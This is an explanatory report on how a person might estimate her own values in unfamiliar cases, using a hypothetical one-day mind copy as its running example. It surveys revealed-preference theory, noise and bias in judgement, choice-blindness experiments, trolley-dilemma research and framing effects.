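# How a person can estimate their own values in unfamiliar situations

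## The question and the ten sources

A person's values are the standards she uses to judge one act or result better than another. Estimating them means working out what they imply for a situation she has never had to judge. Moral philosophers face this problem when they test general rules against strange imagined situations, and psychologists face it when they ask people for opinions on matters those people have never considered. In this report, a *case* is any situation, real or imagined, in which a person could choose or judge. An *unfamiliar case* is one unlike any that the person, or the culture that formed her, has dealt with.

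In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* (May 2023), the economist Robin Hanson asked how people get their values. He says they absorb most of them from the local culture, then mix in their inborn temperament, their own experience and perhaps some thinking. The resulting values are usually detailed enough for the situations people will actually meet, but very vague across all the choices anyone could possibly face. Hanson argues that a person given a random choice from that larger set would hardly know what to do and, if she had to pick, would mostly react to surface features.

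Suppose the draw produced a choice between a million beings who share a single memory and a thousand who forget everything each winter. Most people could answer, but they might choose based on a million being more than a thousand, or on winter sounding bleak. Some of their answers would probably change if "winter" were replaced with "summer", even though the difference is unimportant.

Hanson offers this as an observation and reports no experiment for it. Psychologists who study judgement had already come to a similar view. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to build particular preferences out of more basic values ("labile" means easily shifted). They were arguing against the common working assumption that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions,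 which careful questioning can bring out. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter on measuring labile values, calls this assumption an "article of faith" among researchers. If it is false, a person facing an unfamiliar case cannot rely on a good interviewer to bring out her answer and has to infer it from something else.

In ordinary life the vagueness does little harm, because a person can act like the people around her and expect little criticism for it. That protection weakens as cases get stranger, because she can be less sure that others would extend the shared values the way she does. Hanson is mainly concerned with philosophers and futurists. He thinks most of them project their own culture's values onto distant worlds without allowing for the accidents of history that produced those values.

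### A copy for one day

Suppose a company offers a woman a working copy of her own mind. The company would scan her brain tonight and start the copy, as software, tomorrow morning. The copy would have all her memories, including the memory of saying yes. It would spend the day in a pleasant simulated office, clearing paperwork she has put off for months, and in the evening the company would end it painlessly. She would get the finished paperwork but none of the copy's experience of the day. She believes the copy would be conscious. No such service exists, so she has no habit, law or custom to guide her.

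The offer is simplified from Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Most ems are temporary copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", that last for one short task. A spur may exist for only a couple of subjective hours, according to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Another review, *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), questioned whether emulations of human beings would want so short a life. Hanson replied below the review that he was relying less on rationality than on cultural adaptation. On that view, people who grew up among spurs would have settled attitudes towards them, as people now do towards sleep, but the woman did not grow up among spurs.

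### The ten sources

Hanson lists ten sources that a person in her position can draw on. The names are his, except that his "action intuitions" are called *choice intuitions* here because they concern an imagined choice.

1. *Actual actions*: she looks at what she has done in the past and presumes that she would want to do something similar again.
2. *Choice intuitions*: she imagines a choice and notes which option she leans towards before any reasoning.
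3. *Outcome intuitions*: she imagines a result, however it came about, and notes whether she likes it.
4. *Pattern intuitions*: she notices a simple regularity in her choices or likings and asks herself whether she approves of it.
5. *Associates' data*: she adds the actions and intuitions of people who are close to her or like her.
6. *Interpolation*: she accepts the known cases as they stand and fills in the others, on the assumption that a simple filling is likelier than a complicated one.
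7. *Curve fitting*: she looks for one simple rule to cover all cases and allows it to miss some of the known ones.
8. *Principles*: she takes up the less obvious general rules that theorists propose to account for many choices and intuitions.
9. *Causal origins*: she asks what processes made her the way she is, and lets the answer suggest deeper and simpler rules.
10. *Others' synthesis*: she looks at how other people have put all of this together and tries to do as they do.

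The ten sources do different jobs, so it would be a mistake to count how many favour the copy. Actual actions, choice intuitions, outcome intuitions and associates' data supply evidence about particular cases. Among these, intuitions can cover unfamiliar cases that past actions don't. The woman can consult her intuitions about the copy, for example, but she has no past action involving one. However, an intuition about a strange case may be the reaction to surface features that Hanson describes.

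Interpolation, curve fitting and principles are ways to extend the evidence to cases where there is none. They add assumptions about values, above all that values are fairly simple, but no new observations of the woman. If she concludes from all three that she should refuse the copy, she has used the same evidence in three ways, and an error in it may have affected all three answers.

Causal origins are useful mainly for deciding which evidence to distrust. If she discovered that her horror of copies came from a single film she saw at the age of eight, she might reasonably give it less weight. Pattern intuitions, which are evidence about a rule rather than a case, can also give her reason to distrust other evidence. Hanson observes that most people stand by some of these intuitions even when they conflict with particular acts and intuitions. Anyone who does so has accepted an *error theory*,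 an account of which influences on her acts and intuitions are mistakes by her own standard. (Philosophers also use the term for the view that all moral claims are false.) Hanson thinks the hard question is which influences to keep and which to reject. He considers two extremes, keeping every influence or keeping only the aim of winning at natural selection.

In others' synthesis, other people do all of these jobs and give the woman a finished estimate. She cannot easily see what evidence they used. If she has already counted the same people's intuitions as associates' data, she counts those intuitions twice when she also uses their estimate.

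### Values, preferences, beliefs and passing desires

Hanson treats what people want and what they "see as good" as equivalent. Estimating one's own values requires finer distinctions among the things called "wanting".

A *preference* is a ranking of particular options, such as hiring a human assistant over running the copy. A *value* is a more general and lasting standard behind such rankings, for instance that it is bad for a conscious being to live in dread. According to Fischhoff and colleagues, people form their preferences from their values. They also need beliefs about the facts, which a standard rule of decision theory combines with values. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a review of research on how people decide, gives the rule: list the possible consequences of an action, judge the worth (uᵢ) and probability (pᵢ) of each consequence i, multiply the two,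 and add up the products. The sum, Σ pᵢuᵢ, is the expected worth of the action. The probabilities are beliefs and the worths express values.

In an example with invented numbers, the finished paperwork is worth 10 to the woman, and an evening of dread for the copy as its end approaches would count as a loss of 60. If she thinks the chance of dread is one in ten, the offer has an expected worth of 10 − 6 = 4 and she accepts. If she thinks it is three in ten, the expected worth is 10 − 18 = −8 and she refuses, though her values are the same. A second woman also puts the chance at three in ten, but for her the copy's dread would be a loss of only 20. Her result is 10 − 6 = 4, so she accepts. The first woman, when she is optimistic, makes the same choice as the second but cares three times as much about the copy's suffering, so we can't tell from the choice alone which woman cares more.

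A *passing desire* is one that depends on the moment. The woman may want the copy badly the night before her tax return is due, and may no longer want it by Saturday. The desire may well still be evidence of something lasting, such as how much she hates paperwork. But an estimate of her values should not change from day to day as such desires come and go. One rough test is whether she would still stand by the desire at other times and in other moods.

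Beliefs and values are not always easy to separate. Some people liken the end of a one-day copy to losing a day's memory, and others liken it to a death. They may agree about every physical detail of the procedure, so it is hard to say what observation would settle their disagreement. Part of what looks like a belief about whether the copy *is* the woman may be a value about what is worth preserving in a person.

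### Cases as points, judgements as readings

Several of the ten sources make sense only in light of a comparison that Hanson borrowed from statistics. In *Why Health Is Not Special*, a paper on errors in medical ethics, Hanson (2002) compares moral reasoning to drawing a curve through scattered data points. Each point is an intuition about what is right in a particular circumstance, the curve is a set of general principles, and the gaps between the points and the curve are errors. Hanson used the comparison to argue for overriding some common intuitions about health care. It also applies to a person's own values if "error" means a departure from her own standard rather than from moral truth. She may not have such a standard in unfamiliar cases, and a commenter under the 2023 post held that there is "only a choice to be made".

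Imagine every case as a point in a space. Its position depends on its features: how long a copy lives, whether it suffers, whether it agreed. At each point x there is some value v(x), high if the person's standards favour what happens there and low if they oppose it. She cannot look v(x) up. What she has are readings, each an act or an intuition, and a reading can be written as

r = v(x) + b(x) + e

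where e is *noise* and b(x) is *bias*. Noise is error that varies at random, with her mood or with the order in which questions come up, and it averages out. Bias is error that leans one way, and it does not.

Asking herself more often reduces the noise in her estimate but not the bias. Suppose the copy rates −2 by her standards, a mild no, on a scale from −10 to +10. Her readings have a bias of +3, because she stands to gain a free day, and noise with a standard deviation of 4, so a single reading could fall almost anywhere. If she asks herself on 16 occasions, and the noise is independent each time, the noise in the average shrinks to 4/√16 = 1, and the average settles near −2 + 3 = +1. After 400 occasions the noise is down to 0.2 but the average is still near +1, so she has become more confident in a yes that her values do not support.

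The same influence, such as wording, can be noise in one setting and bias in another. The reviewer for Reason wrote that spurs "end" and immediately explained that this meant "die", while a company with copies to sell would presumably prefer a softer verb. The effects of wording may roughly cancel if the woman hears the offer phrased in many different ways, but not if she only ever reads the company's brochure. Errors can also be correlated across similar cases, as Hanson notes, so ten questions about slightly different copies may tell her little more than one. The philosopher Nicholas Beckstead reasons similarly. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, he concludes that the more bias we expect in moral intuitions, the less a theory's fit with them should count in its favour.

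Even perfect readings alone cannot settle an unfamiliar case, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points and differ elsewhere. Something has to favour some curves over others before the data come in. In statistics, this is a *prior*, the probability given to each candidate rule in advance. A *simplicity prior* gives simpler rules more probability. To compare two rules, one multiplies each rule's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed readings given the rule and its expected errors.

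Interpolation and curve fitting both use a simplicity prior, but interpolation takes the known cases as correct, while curve fitting allows that some are wrong. The more error a person expects in her readings, the simpler the rule she has reason to prefer. *Extrapolation* extends a rule beyond the range of the known cases, where there are no readings on the far side to constrain it. A rule can be too simple, but the opposite danger is *overfitting*, which means following the known cases so closely that the rule copies their errors. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches* points out that someone who keeps adding variables can always find a rule that reproduces past decisions as accurately as she likes, but the rule then fails on new cases.

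In the case of the copy, the woman's estimate may depend almost entirely on her prior. Under one rule, the end of a conscious mind is always a serious loss. A second rule makes an exception for a mind whose memories almost all live on in someone else. None of the minds she has met had copies, so the two rules give the same verdict in every case she has seen, and their likelihoods are equal. If she initially thought the first rule three times as probable as the second, she will still think so after reviewing her whole life, and more evidence of the same kind would not change that. It also isn't obvious which rule is simpler. "The loss of a person's memories and character is bad" is about as short as "the end of a conscious mind is bad", and it gives much the same verdict as the rule with the exception. Hanson thinks people can reasonably argue about what kind of simplicity to expect and how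 much, and in a case like this one the answer could depend on that.

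## What past actions show

The first source on Hanson's list is what a person has done. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed working out what consumers prefer from what they buy, a method economists call *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that A is at least as good as B by her standards. If B was also cheaper, A is strictly better by her standards, because she could have bought B and kept the difference.

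### How consistent choices limit the next one

It takes at least two purchases to show an inconsistency. If a shopper buys A when B was cheaper, and later buys B when A was cheaper, no fixed ranking explains both choices. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey what economists have built on this idea. The central condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), rules out such loops of any length. For example, a record of purchases fails if A was chosen over B, B over C and C over A, and at least one of the rejected baskets was cheaper than the one chosen. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe a way to check this that Hal Varian suggested in 1982. One lists the baskets that each purchase was chosen over, joins these comparisons into chains, and looks for a chain that leads back to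 its start.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record without loops always fits some utility function. A utility function gives every basket a number, and it fits the record if each basket she bought had the highest number of all those she could afford. The theorem assumes that some small change to any basket would please her more. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without such an assumption, any record would fit some utility function, because someone who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

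Suppose the woman with the unfinished paperwork spends 10 a week on a bookkeeper's hours and on lunches out. In the first week an hour costs 1 and a lunch costs 2, and she buys six hours and two lunches. In the second week an hour costs 2 and a lunch costs 1, and she buys two hours and six lunches. Each basket would have cost 14 in the other week, which is more than her budget of 10. She therefore never turned down either basket for the other, so the two purchases cannot conflict.

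In the third week both goods cost 1 each, and she spends all of her 8. Each of her old baskets now costs exactly 8, so whatever she buys must be at least as good to her as both. She therefore can't buy (7, 1) without contradicting her choice in the first week. That week (7, 1) would have cost only 9, but she bought (6, 2) instead, so she must strictly prefer (6, 2).

| Basket in week three | Cost at week-one prices | Cost at week-two prices | Consistent with her past? |
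|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 7) | 15 | 9 | No |
| (2, 6) | 14 | 10 | Yes |
| (4, 4) | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| (6, 2) | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| (7, 1) | 9 | 15 | No |

In general, q hours and 8 − q lunches would have cost q + 2(8 − q) = 16 − q in the first week. For her choices to be consistent, this has to be at least 10, so q is at most 6. In the second week they would have cost 2q + (8 − q) = 8 + q, which also has to be at least 10, so q is at least 2. A consistent choice is therefore between 2 and 6 hours, which is half of the range she could afford. Crawford and De Rock describe forecasts of this kind and note that further observations can only narrow the range or leave it unchanged.

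The limits hold only close to the old budgets. If she had 20 to spend at the third week's prices, every split would be consistent with her past choices, because any basket worth 20 now would have cost at least 20 in both earlier weeks. She couldn't have afforded any of these baskets then, so she never rejected one. Even with two familiar goods, her record puts no limit on how she would spend a much larger income.

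A good she has never met gets no limit at all. Suppose the company now sells her hours of a copy's time at 1 each, with the other prices still at 1 and 8 to spend. Let a be bookkeeper's hours, b lunches and c copy hours, and take this utility function:

u = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) + kc

The first part is the smaller of the two sums. It equals 10 for each of her earlier purchases, and no other basket she could have afforded in those weeks would have scored higher, so the function fits her record. Copy time was not on sale then, so c was zero and k had no effect. In the new week, her choice depends on k. The old goods can give her at most 12, from (4, 4), which is 1.5 per unit of money, so she buys no copy time if k is 1 and spends all 8 on it if k is 2. A negative k, for someone who thinks running the copy is wrong, fits her past purchases just as well.

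Her purchases don't show whether a copy's hour is like a bookkeeper's hour in the ways she cares about, which is the question she started with. She could get a limit by treating the two as the same because both produce finished paperwork, but she would then be assuming the answer to that question.

### When better options only win more often

Real people sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose she had bought (2, 4) in the first week and (4, 2) in the second. Each basket cost her 10 and would have cost 8 in the other week, so her choices imply that each is strictly better than the other. Afriat suggested in 1973 that economists measure how much wasted spending would explain such a record. The contradiction goes away if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of what she spent. Someone who needs this 20% allowance is further from having one steady ranking than someone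 who needs 2%.

Another approach builds the mistakes into the theory of choice. Better options get chosen more often, but not always. In a common version of this rule, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = exp(αu(A)) / [exp(αu(A)) + exp(αu(B))]

where u(A) and u(B) are the worths of the options to her and α measures how reliably she picks the better one. If α is zero she chooses at random, and as α grows she approaches a perfect chooser. With α = 1, an option worth 1 more than its rival wins about 73% of the time, and an option worth 3 more wins about 95% of the time. Given a prior over utility functions, this rule supplies the likelihoods for estimating her values from her choices.

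This version can use how often she chose each option, while the consistency test uses only which options she chose over others. Choosing tea 95% of the time suggests a stronger preference than choosing it 55% of the time. However, the frequency depends only on α multiplied by the difference in worth. A gap of 1 with α = 1 and a gap of 5 with α = 0.2 both give 73%, so a person who cares mildly and chooses carefully looks the same as one who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. To tell them apart, an observer has to assume something about α or compare with some other choice.

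### Ignorance, weak will and habit

The rule above treats every mistake as random. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman object that many mistakes are systematic. Their example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who relies on how often she smokes would predict her next cigarette very well, but would also conclude that she values smoking. Watching her for more days would not correct that conclusion, because her actions are systematically biased.

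Evans and colleagues model two sources of bias. One is false belief. Someone who walks to a noodle shop, not knowing it is closed, and ends up in the café next door may still prefer noodles. The other is a pull towards sooner results, which they model by dividing a result's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the pull (a different k from the one above). With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 she takes the $100 instead.

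People differ in whether they foresee giving in to temptation. In the paper's running example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in if she passed the shop, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café. With a model that allows for temptation, we can infer a lot about Alice's preferences from her walk. Unless she is behaving almost at random, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she
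 went into the doughnut shop.

The researchers then asked people to make the same inferences. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated possible explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second, people without that evidence wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for a walk like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. A third experiment showed 50 people a walker who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Of these, 54% said that the walker preferred the café, so those people did not equate the most frequent choice with the most valued. The model gave that answer a probability of 59%, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

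The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the observers may have been evenly split. The result is good evidence that they did not simply count choices, but only weak evidence that they could infer the preference behind them. The walker was also invented, so there was no real preference to identify. The experiments therefore test whether the model agrees with human judgements about other people, not whether those judgements are accurate.

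Habit also distorts what past actions show about a person's values. A woman who chose her brand of coffee ten years ago and has bought it every week since has made about 500 purchases but perhaps only one decision. An observer who treats the purchases as 500 independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Her choices on the few occasions when something broke the habit, such as a move to a new town, may be better evidence than all the purchases in between.

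A person looking back on her own actions can correct for some of this, because she often remembers what she believed at the time and knows which acts she regretted. But regret can be mistaken too. If she planned one thing and gave in to another, she has to decide which better reflects her values, and her behaviour alone can't settle that.

### One act, several motives

Even a choice made with full knowledge and a firm will can have more than one explanation. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied this with a simple game in which one player chooses between two fixed splits of points and the other has to accept the result. Suppose the chooser picks three points each over five for herself and one for the other player. She may want the other player to have more, or she may dislike being ahead, and either motive would lead her to the same choice.

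Such motives can be distinguished only when the payoffs vary widely. Stanley and colleagues drew every payoff at random from one to five, which gives 625 possible games, and had 73 students play repeatedly against each other. They compared 526 utility functions and chose one with seven parameters: weights on one's own payoff, on the other's payoff, on being behind and on being ahead, and three exponents for how sharply reactions grow with the stakes.

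To test how much 60 choices can reveal, the researchers simulated choosers with known weights and tried to recover those weights from their choices. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.83 for the weight on one's own payoff and 0.86 for the weight on the other's. It fell to 0.71 for dislike of being behind, 0.60 for dislike of being ahead, and under 0.4 for two of the exponents. The average correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.97 for the best function with one quantity to estimate and 0.44 for the best with nine. With the same number of choices, a more detailed description of a person's motives was generally less reliable.

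The real students weighted their own payoff, on average, about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. That figure comes from only 30 of them, because the researchers removed everyone with a negative weight on either payoff. A third of all choosers had a negative weight on the other player's. The students played for points and received course credit, and they had eight seconds for each decision. They could also meet the same opponent again, so some apparent kindness or spite may have been tactical. When the researchers allowed a second utility function, it described 37 of the 73 students better than the one that fit best overall. Someone who adopted the nine-to-one ratio as her own might therefore be relying on a formula that doesn't suit her.

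The economist Amartya Sen had a more basic objection to inferring values from choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he separated *sympathy* from *commitment*. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy and your own welfare improves. If the thought doesn't make you feel worse, but you act to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment, perhaps leaving yourself worse off. An economist who assumes that people choose whatever is best for them will misread an act of commitment.

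Sen mainly objected to inferring a person's welfare from her choices. Commitment is less of a problem for someone estimating her own values, since a standard she will make sacrifices to uphold is a value in the sense used here. But the same behaviour could also come from a constraint, such as a rule at work or fear of what the neighbours would think. Sen also showed that a person with steady values can fail a consistency test. A guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two may leave the last one, so she seems to prefer an apple to nothing in the first case and nothing to an apple in the second. Her choices are consistent if she values not taking the last apple, but an observer will see this only if he describes her options as "the last apple" and "one of several apples".

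A simulation shows how hard it can be to separate the influence of values and social norms on past actions. In *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020), Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues programmed agents to divide a sum of 1,000 with a partner who could reject the split. Each agent's demand was a weighted average of what its values favoured and what it considered normal. Suppose an agent demands 600 where 500 is normal. It may favour 600 and ignore the norm, favour 700 and give the norm half the weight, or favour 800 and give the norm two thirds. Watching more rounds does not always show which explanation is right. The researchers got more confident estimates by presenting the agents with new situations, and needed fewer questions when they asked about alternatives to what had already happened.

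A person who has always visited her mother on Sundays can look for a Sunday when nobody would have known or minded if she had stayed home, and recall what she did. If she has to imagine such a Sunday, she is relying on choice intuitions rather than past actions, and those have their own problems.

### Reasons given afterwards

A more obvious way to separate motives is to ask people why they acted. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tried this with a survey on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Residents divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave written reasons, 3,229 in all. Somebody who supports solar panels may care about sustainability or saving money, and the points alone do not show which. When the points and reasons suggested different values, the researchers gave priority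 to the reasons. Their estimates then matched those of human evaluators more closely.

However, the evaluators could not observe the residents' thinking directly either. Liscio and colleagues rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deliberating. If a choice came from deliberation about values, those values should appear in the explanation. Psychologists have given reasons to doubt how often choices come from such deliberation.

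In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly learn their own attitudes by watching what they do. According to his *self-perception theory*, a person whose inner cues are weak or ambiguous has to infer her attitudes from her behavior, much as an outside observer would. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may reason that he must, since he is always eating it.

Bem used the theory to reinterpret an experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith (1959). Students did a dull task, and the experimenters then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next person that it was fun. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger and Carlsmith thought that the students paid $1 had changed their attitude to relieve the discomfort of having lied for so little. Bem explained the result without assuming any discomfort.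 A student who praises the task for $20 can easily explain his praise by the money, while one who does it for $1 may conclude that he didn't mind the task. When Bem described the situation to outsiders and asked them to guess the students' attitudes, their guesses followed the same pattern. This shows that an observer's reasoning is enough to produce the result, though not that the students reasoned this way.

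If Bem is right, a person may infer her motives from her own past actions. If she then treated her account of those motives as further evidence of her values, she would be counting the same actions twice.

The choice-blindness experiments test such accounts more directly. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. They then handed each person the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen pairs they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time in about 13% of these trials. Including people who said later that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%.

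Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some of them mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally picked wasn't wearing any, so they could not have been his reason. The researchers also compared explanations of swapped choices with those of real ones, including how certain and specific they were, and found little difference. So a speaker's confidence is not much help in telling a true account from an invented one.

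Because people may not care much about a choice between two strangers' faces, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg repeated the idea with moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with statements about general principles or current issues, on a paper survey attached to a clipboard. As a participant turned the pages, a slip of paper peeled away and left two of the statements reversed. For example, a statement in favour of forbidding large-scale government surveillance of e-mail became one in favour of permitting it. The ratings stayed in place, so they now expressed the opposite view. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants missed more than half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many argued clearly for a position they had rejected minutes earlier.

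The swap experiments show that people can give a fluent and sincere explanation without any access to what moved them, and that they usually can't tell when they are doing it. They do not prove that the original choices had no reasons behind them. A man may have picked a woman's face for her smile and then, misled about which face he had picked, answered an odd question as best he could. Some survey participants may also have had only a slight opinion, which would make its reversal easy to miss.

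Suppose the woman remembers refusing to let a company clone her dog, and now says she refused because she objects to creating a mind for convenience. That principle would count strongly against the one-day copy. But she may have refused because of the price and found the principle later, while thinking about copies. A note she wrote before she decided would be much better evidence of her reasons than her memory is now. Without one, she can check whether the supposed principle fits other things she did, such as buying a puppy to keep an older dog company.

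## Intuitions about imagined choices and imagined outcomes

The woman has never done anything involving a copy of herself, but she can imagine the offer and notice how she reacts. Reluctance to sign the company's form would be a choice intuition. To find her outcome intuition, she could imagine hearing that a copy of her had lived for a day and ended because of a clerical error. She would have had no part in it, so her reaction would be to the outcome and not to anything she did.

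### When the two disagree

Two well-known cases in philosophy separate these intuitions. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. A review by the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2013) reports that a great majority of people would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, but only a small minority would in the footbridge case. The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) notes in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that the pattern appears in many cultures and that very few people can give a coherent reason for it.

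Suppose a gust of wind blows the man off the bridge and his body stops the trolley. Someone who would refuse to push him may still think this a better result than five deaths. She then intuitively favours the outcome but opposes choosing to cause it.

She may be consistent, because one of her standards may be that she must not kill, which applies to her own acts but not to the wind. But her horror at pushing might instead be a reaction that her standards don't support. Knowing how people come to feel such horror would help to tell which explanation is right.

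### How an act gets a value of its own

Psychologists used to explain the trolley cases as a contest between emotion and reasoning. Cushman thinks this division fails because both responses require emotion and reasoning. Someone who prefers to save five people has to care about them, and someone who recoils from pushing a person has to work out who is touching whom. He proposes instead that one process attaches value to actions and another to outcomes.

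He takes the idea from research on how animals and machines learn from reward. A *model-free* learner keeps a number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every try:

new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)

Here a is a fraction that sets the speed of learning. If the old value is 1.3, the reward is 2.0 and a is 0.3, the new value is about 1.5. An action that brings no reward itself also gains value if it leads to a situation where a valuable action is available. A rat can therefore learn a long route to food without knowing where it leads, because each turn becomes attractive in itself. A *model-based* learner instead keeps a map of what leads to what, and works out the value of an action from its expected results.

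The difference shows up when a reward loses its value. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it is full, and then put it back by the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, as a model-free learner would, but under others it behaves more as if it knew that the lever only produces food it doesn't want. Cushman concludes that rats, like people, can learn in both ways.

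People also seem to dislike some actions apart from their results. In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and colleagues had people perform pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. Participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched the same act or made a similar movement that didn't mimic harm. They expected no injury, and if they were reacting to an imagined one, watching should have narrowed their blood vessels just as much.

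Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) connected this dislike to moral judgement. They asked people how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a fake knife in a play, or to see a football player break his leg. Aversion to the harmless stabbing strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person to save several, while aversion to the real injury predicted it weakly or not at all. The link with the stabbing was strong even when people did the two tasks two years apart. These are correlations, but they suggest that people who object to the push are reacting largely to the kind of act involved.

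In *Models of morality*, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett (2013) gives a similar account and adds a third process, *Pavlovian* reflexes that make people hold back when they expect something bad. In her model, each of the three processes gives an action a value, and the sum determines how likely a person is to choose it. She uses the model to explain why people object more to pushing the man than to dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, even though his body stops the trolley either way. Children learn early that pushing people, unlike flipping switches, leads to tears and punishment.

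Crockett also suggests why people accept a death more easily as a side effect than as a means. When people think through a plan, they tend to stop at the first horrible result and give less weight to whatever lies beyond it. Suppose saving five counts as +5, one death counts as −1, and everything on the branch with the death gets half weight. On the side track, the rescue doesn't depend on the death, so the plan scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue lies beyond the death, so the plan scores half of 5 − 1, which is 2. Without this discounting, both plans would score 4. Crockett reports no new experiment but argues that her model fits earlier findings on brain injury, serotonin and stress.

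If Cushman and Crockett are right, the woman's choice intuition may depend on details that make no difference to the copy. Signing a form has never led to anything terrible in her life, so she may feel only mild reluctance. The copy's end is also a side effect of completing the paperwork, which by Crockett's account makes it easy to disregard. Suppose the contract instead required her to end the copy herself, by pressing a key while it looked at her from a screen. The copy would have the same day and the same painless end. If she would sign the form but firmly refuse to press the key, she would have learned that she dislikes ending a copy herself, but nothing more about how bad the ending is.

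### Imagined and real choices

An imagined choice has no real consequences, so people may not act as they imagine they would. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this at Ghent University in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). One by one, 192 students entered a room with an electroshock machine and two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

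Of the students who only imagined the choice, 34% declined to press the button, compared with 16% of those in the room. The odds of declining were about 2.7 times as high in the imagined version. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017).

The researchers also asked whether students' answers to ten other imagined dilemmas predicted what they did about the mice. Students who were more willing to sacrifice one to save several in those dilemmas were also more willing to press the imagined button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.21). For the real button, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily have been due to chance. However, among students who faced the real button, those who favoured such sacrifices doubted their decision less and were less uncomfortable with it.

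Two critics, Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt, found no significant difference between the two associations (2.14 and 1.35). Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and replied that the experiment was too small to settle the question. They still thought imagined answers had little value for predicting behaviour.

Imagined answers fared better in a later experiment with human victims. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. The people at risk were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same research, gives a sample of 438 and reports that it made no difference whether participants had to cause the harm up close or from a distance.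 This is surprising if a learned aversion to hands-on harm affects real choices as strongly as it seems to affect imagined ones.

Participants in the human experiment chose twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. A dilemma with only one choice would not have revealed this concern for fairness.

The real choice isn't a definitive measure of what someone values. The students with the mice had 20 seconds to decide, with an experimenter in the room. On average they were also 55% sure that the machine would deliver no shock, so for many of them the choice was only partly real. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge an imagined dilemma because they have never faced one like it, or may answer in a way that makes them look virtuous. The woman can reduce the influence of wanting to look virtuous by writing down her answer where nobody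 else will see it, but she can't do much about her inexperience before she has to decide.

### The order and wording of the questions

An intuition can also depend on what a person was thinking about just before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral cases, in varying order, to over 300 professional philosophers, about 750 other academics and nearly 1,400 people outside universities. The pairs included versions of the footbridge and switch cases. People who judged the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two cases as equally bad, apparently because they found it harder to excuse the switch after condemning the push. The effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

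Wording can have a larger effect. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most students, 72%, chose the certain programme. When the researchers described that programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% of a second group chose it.

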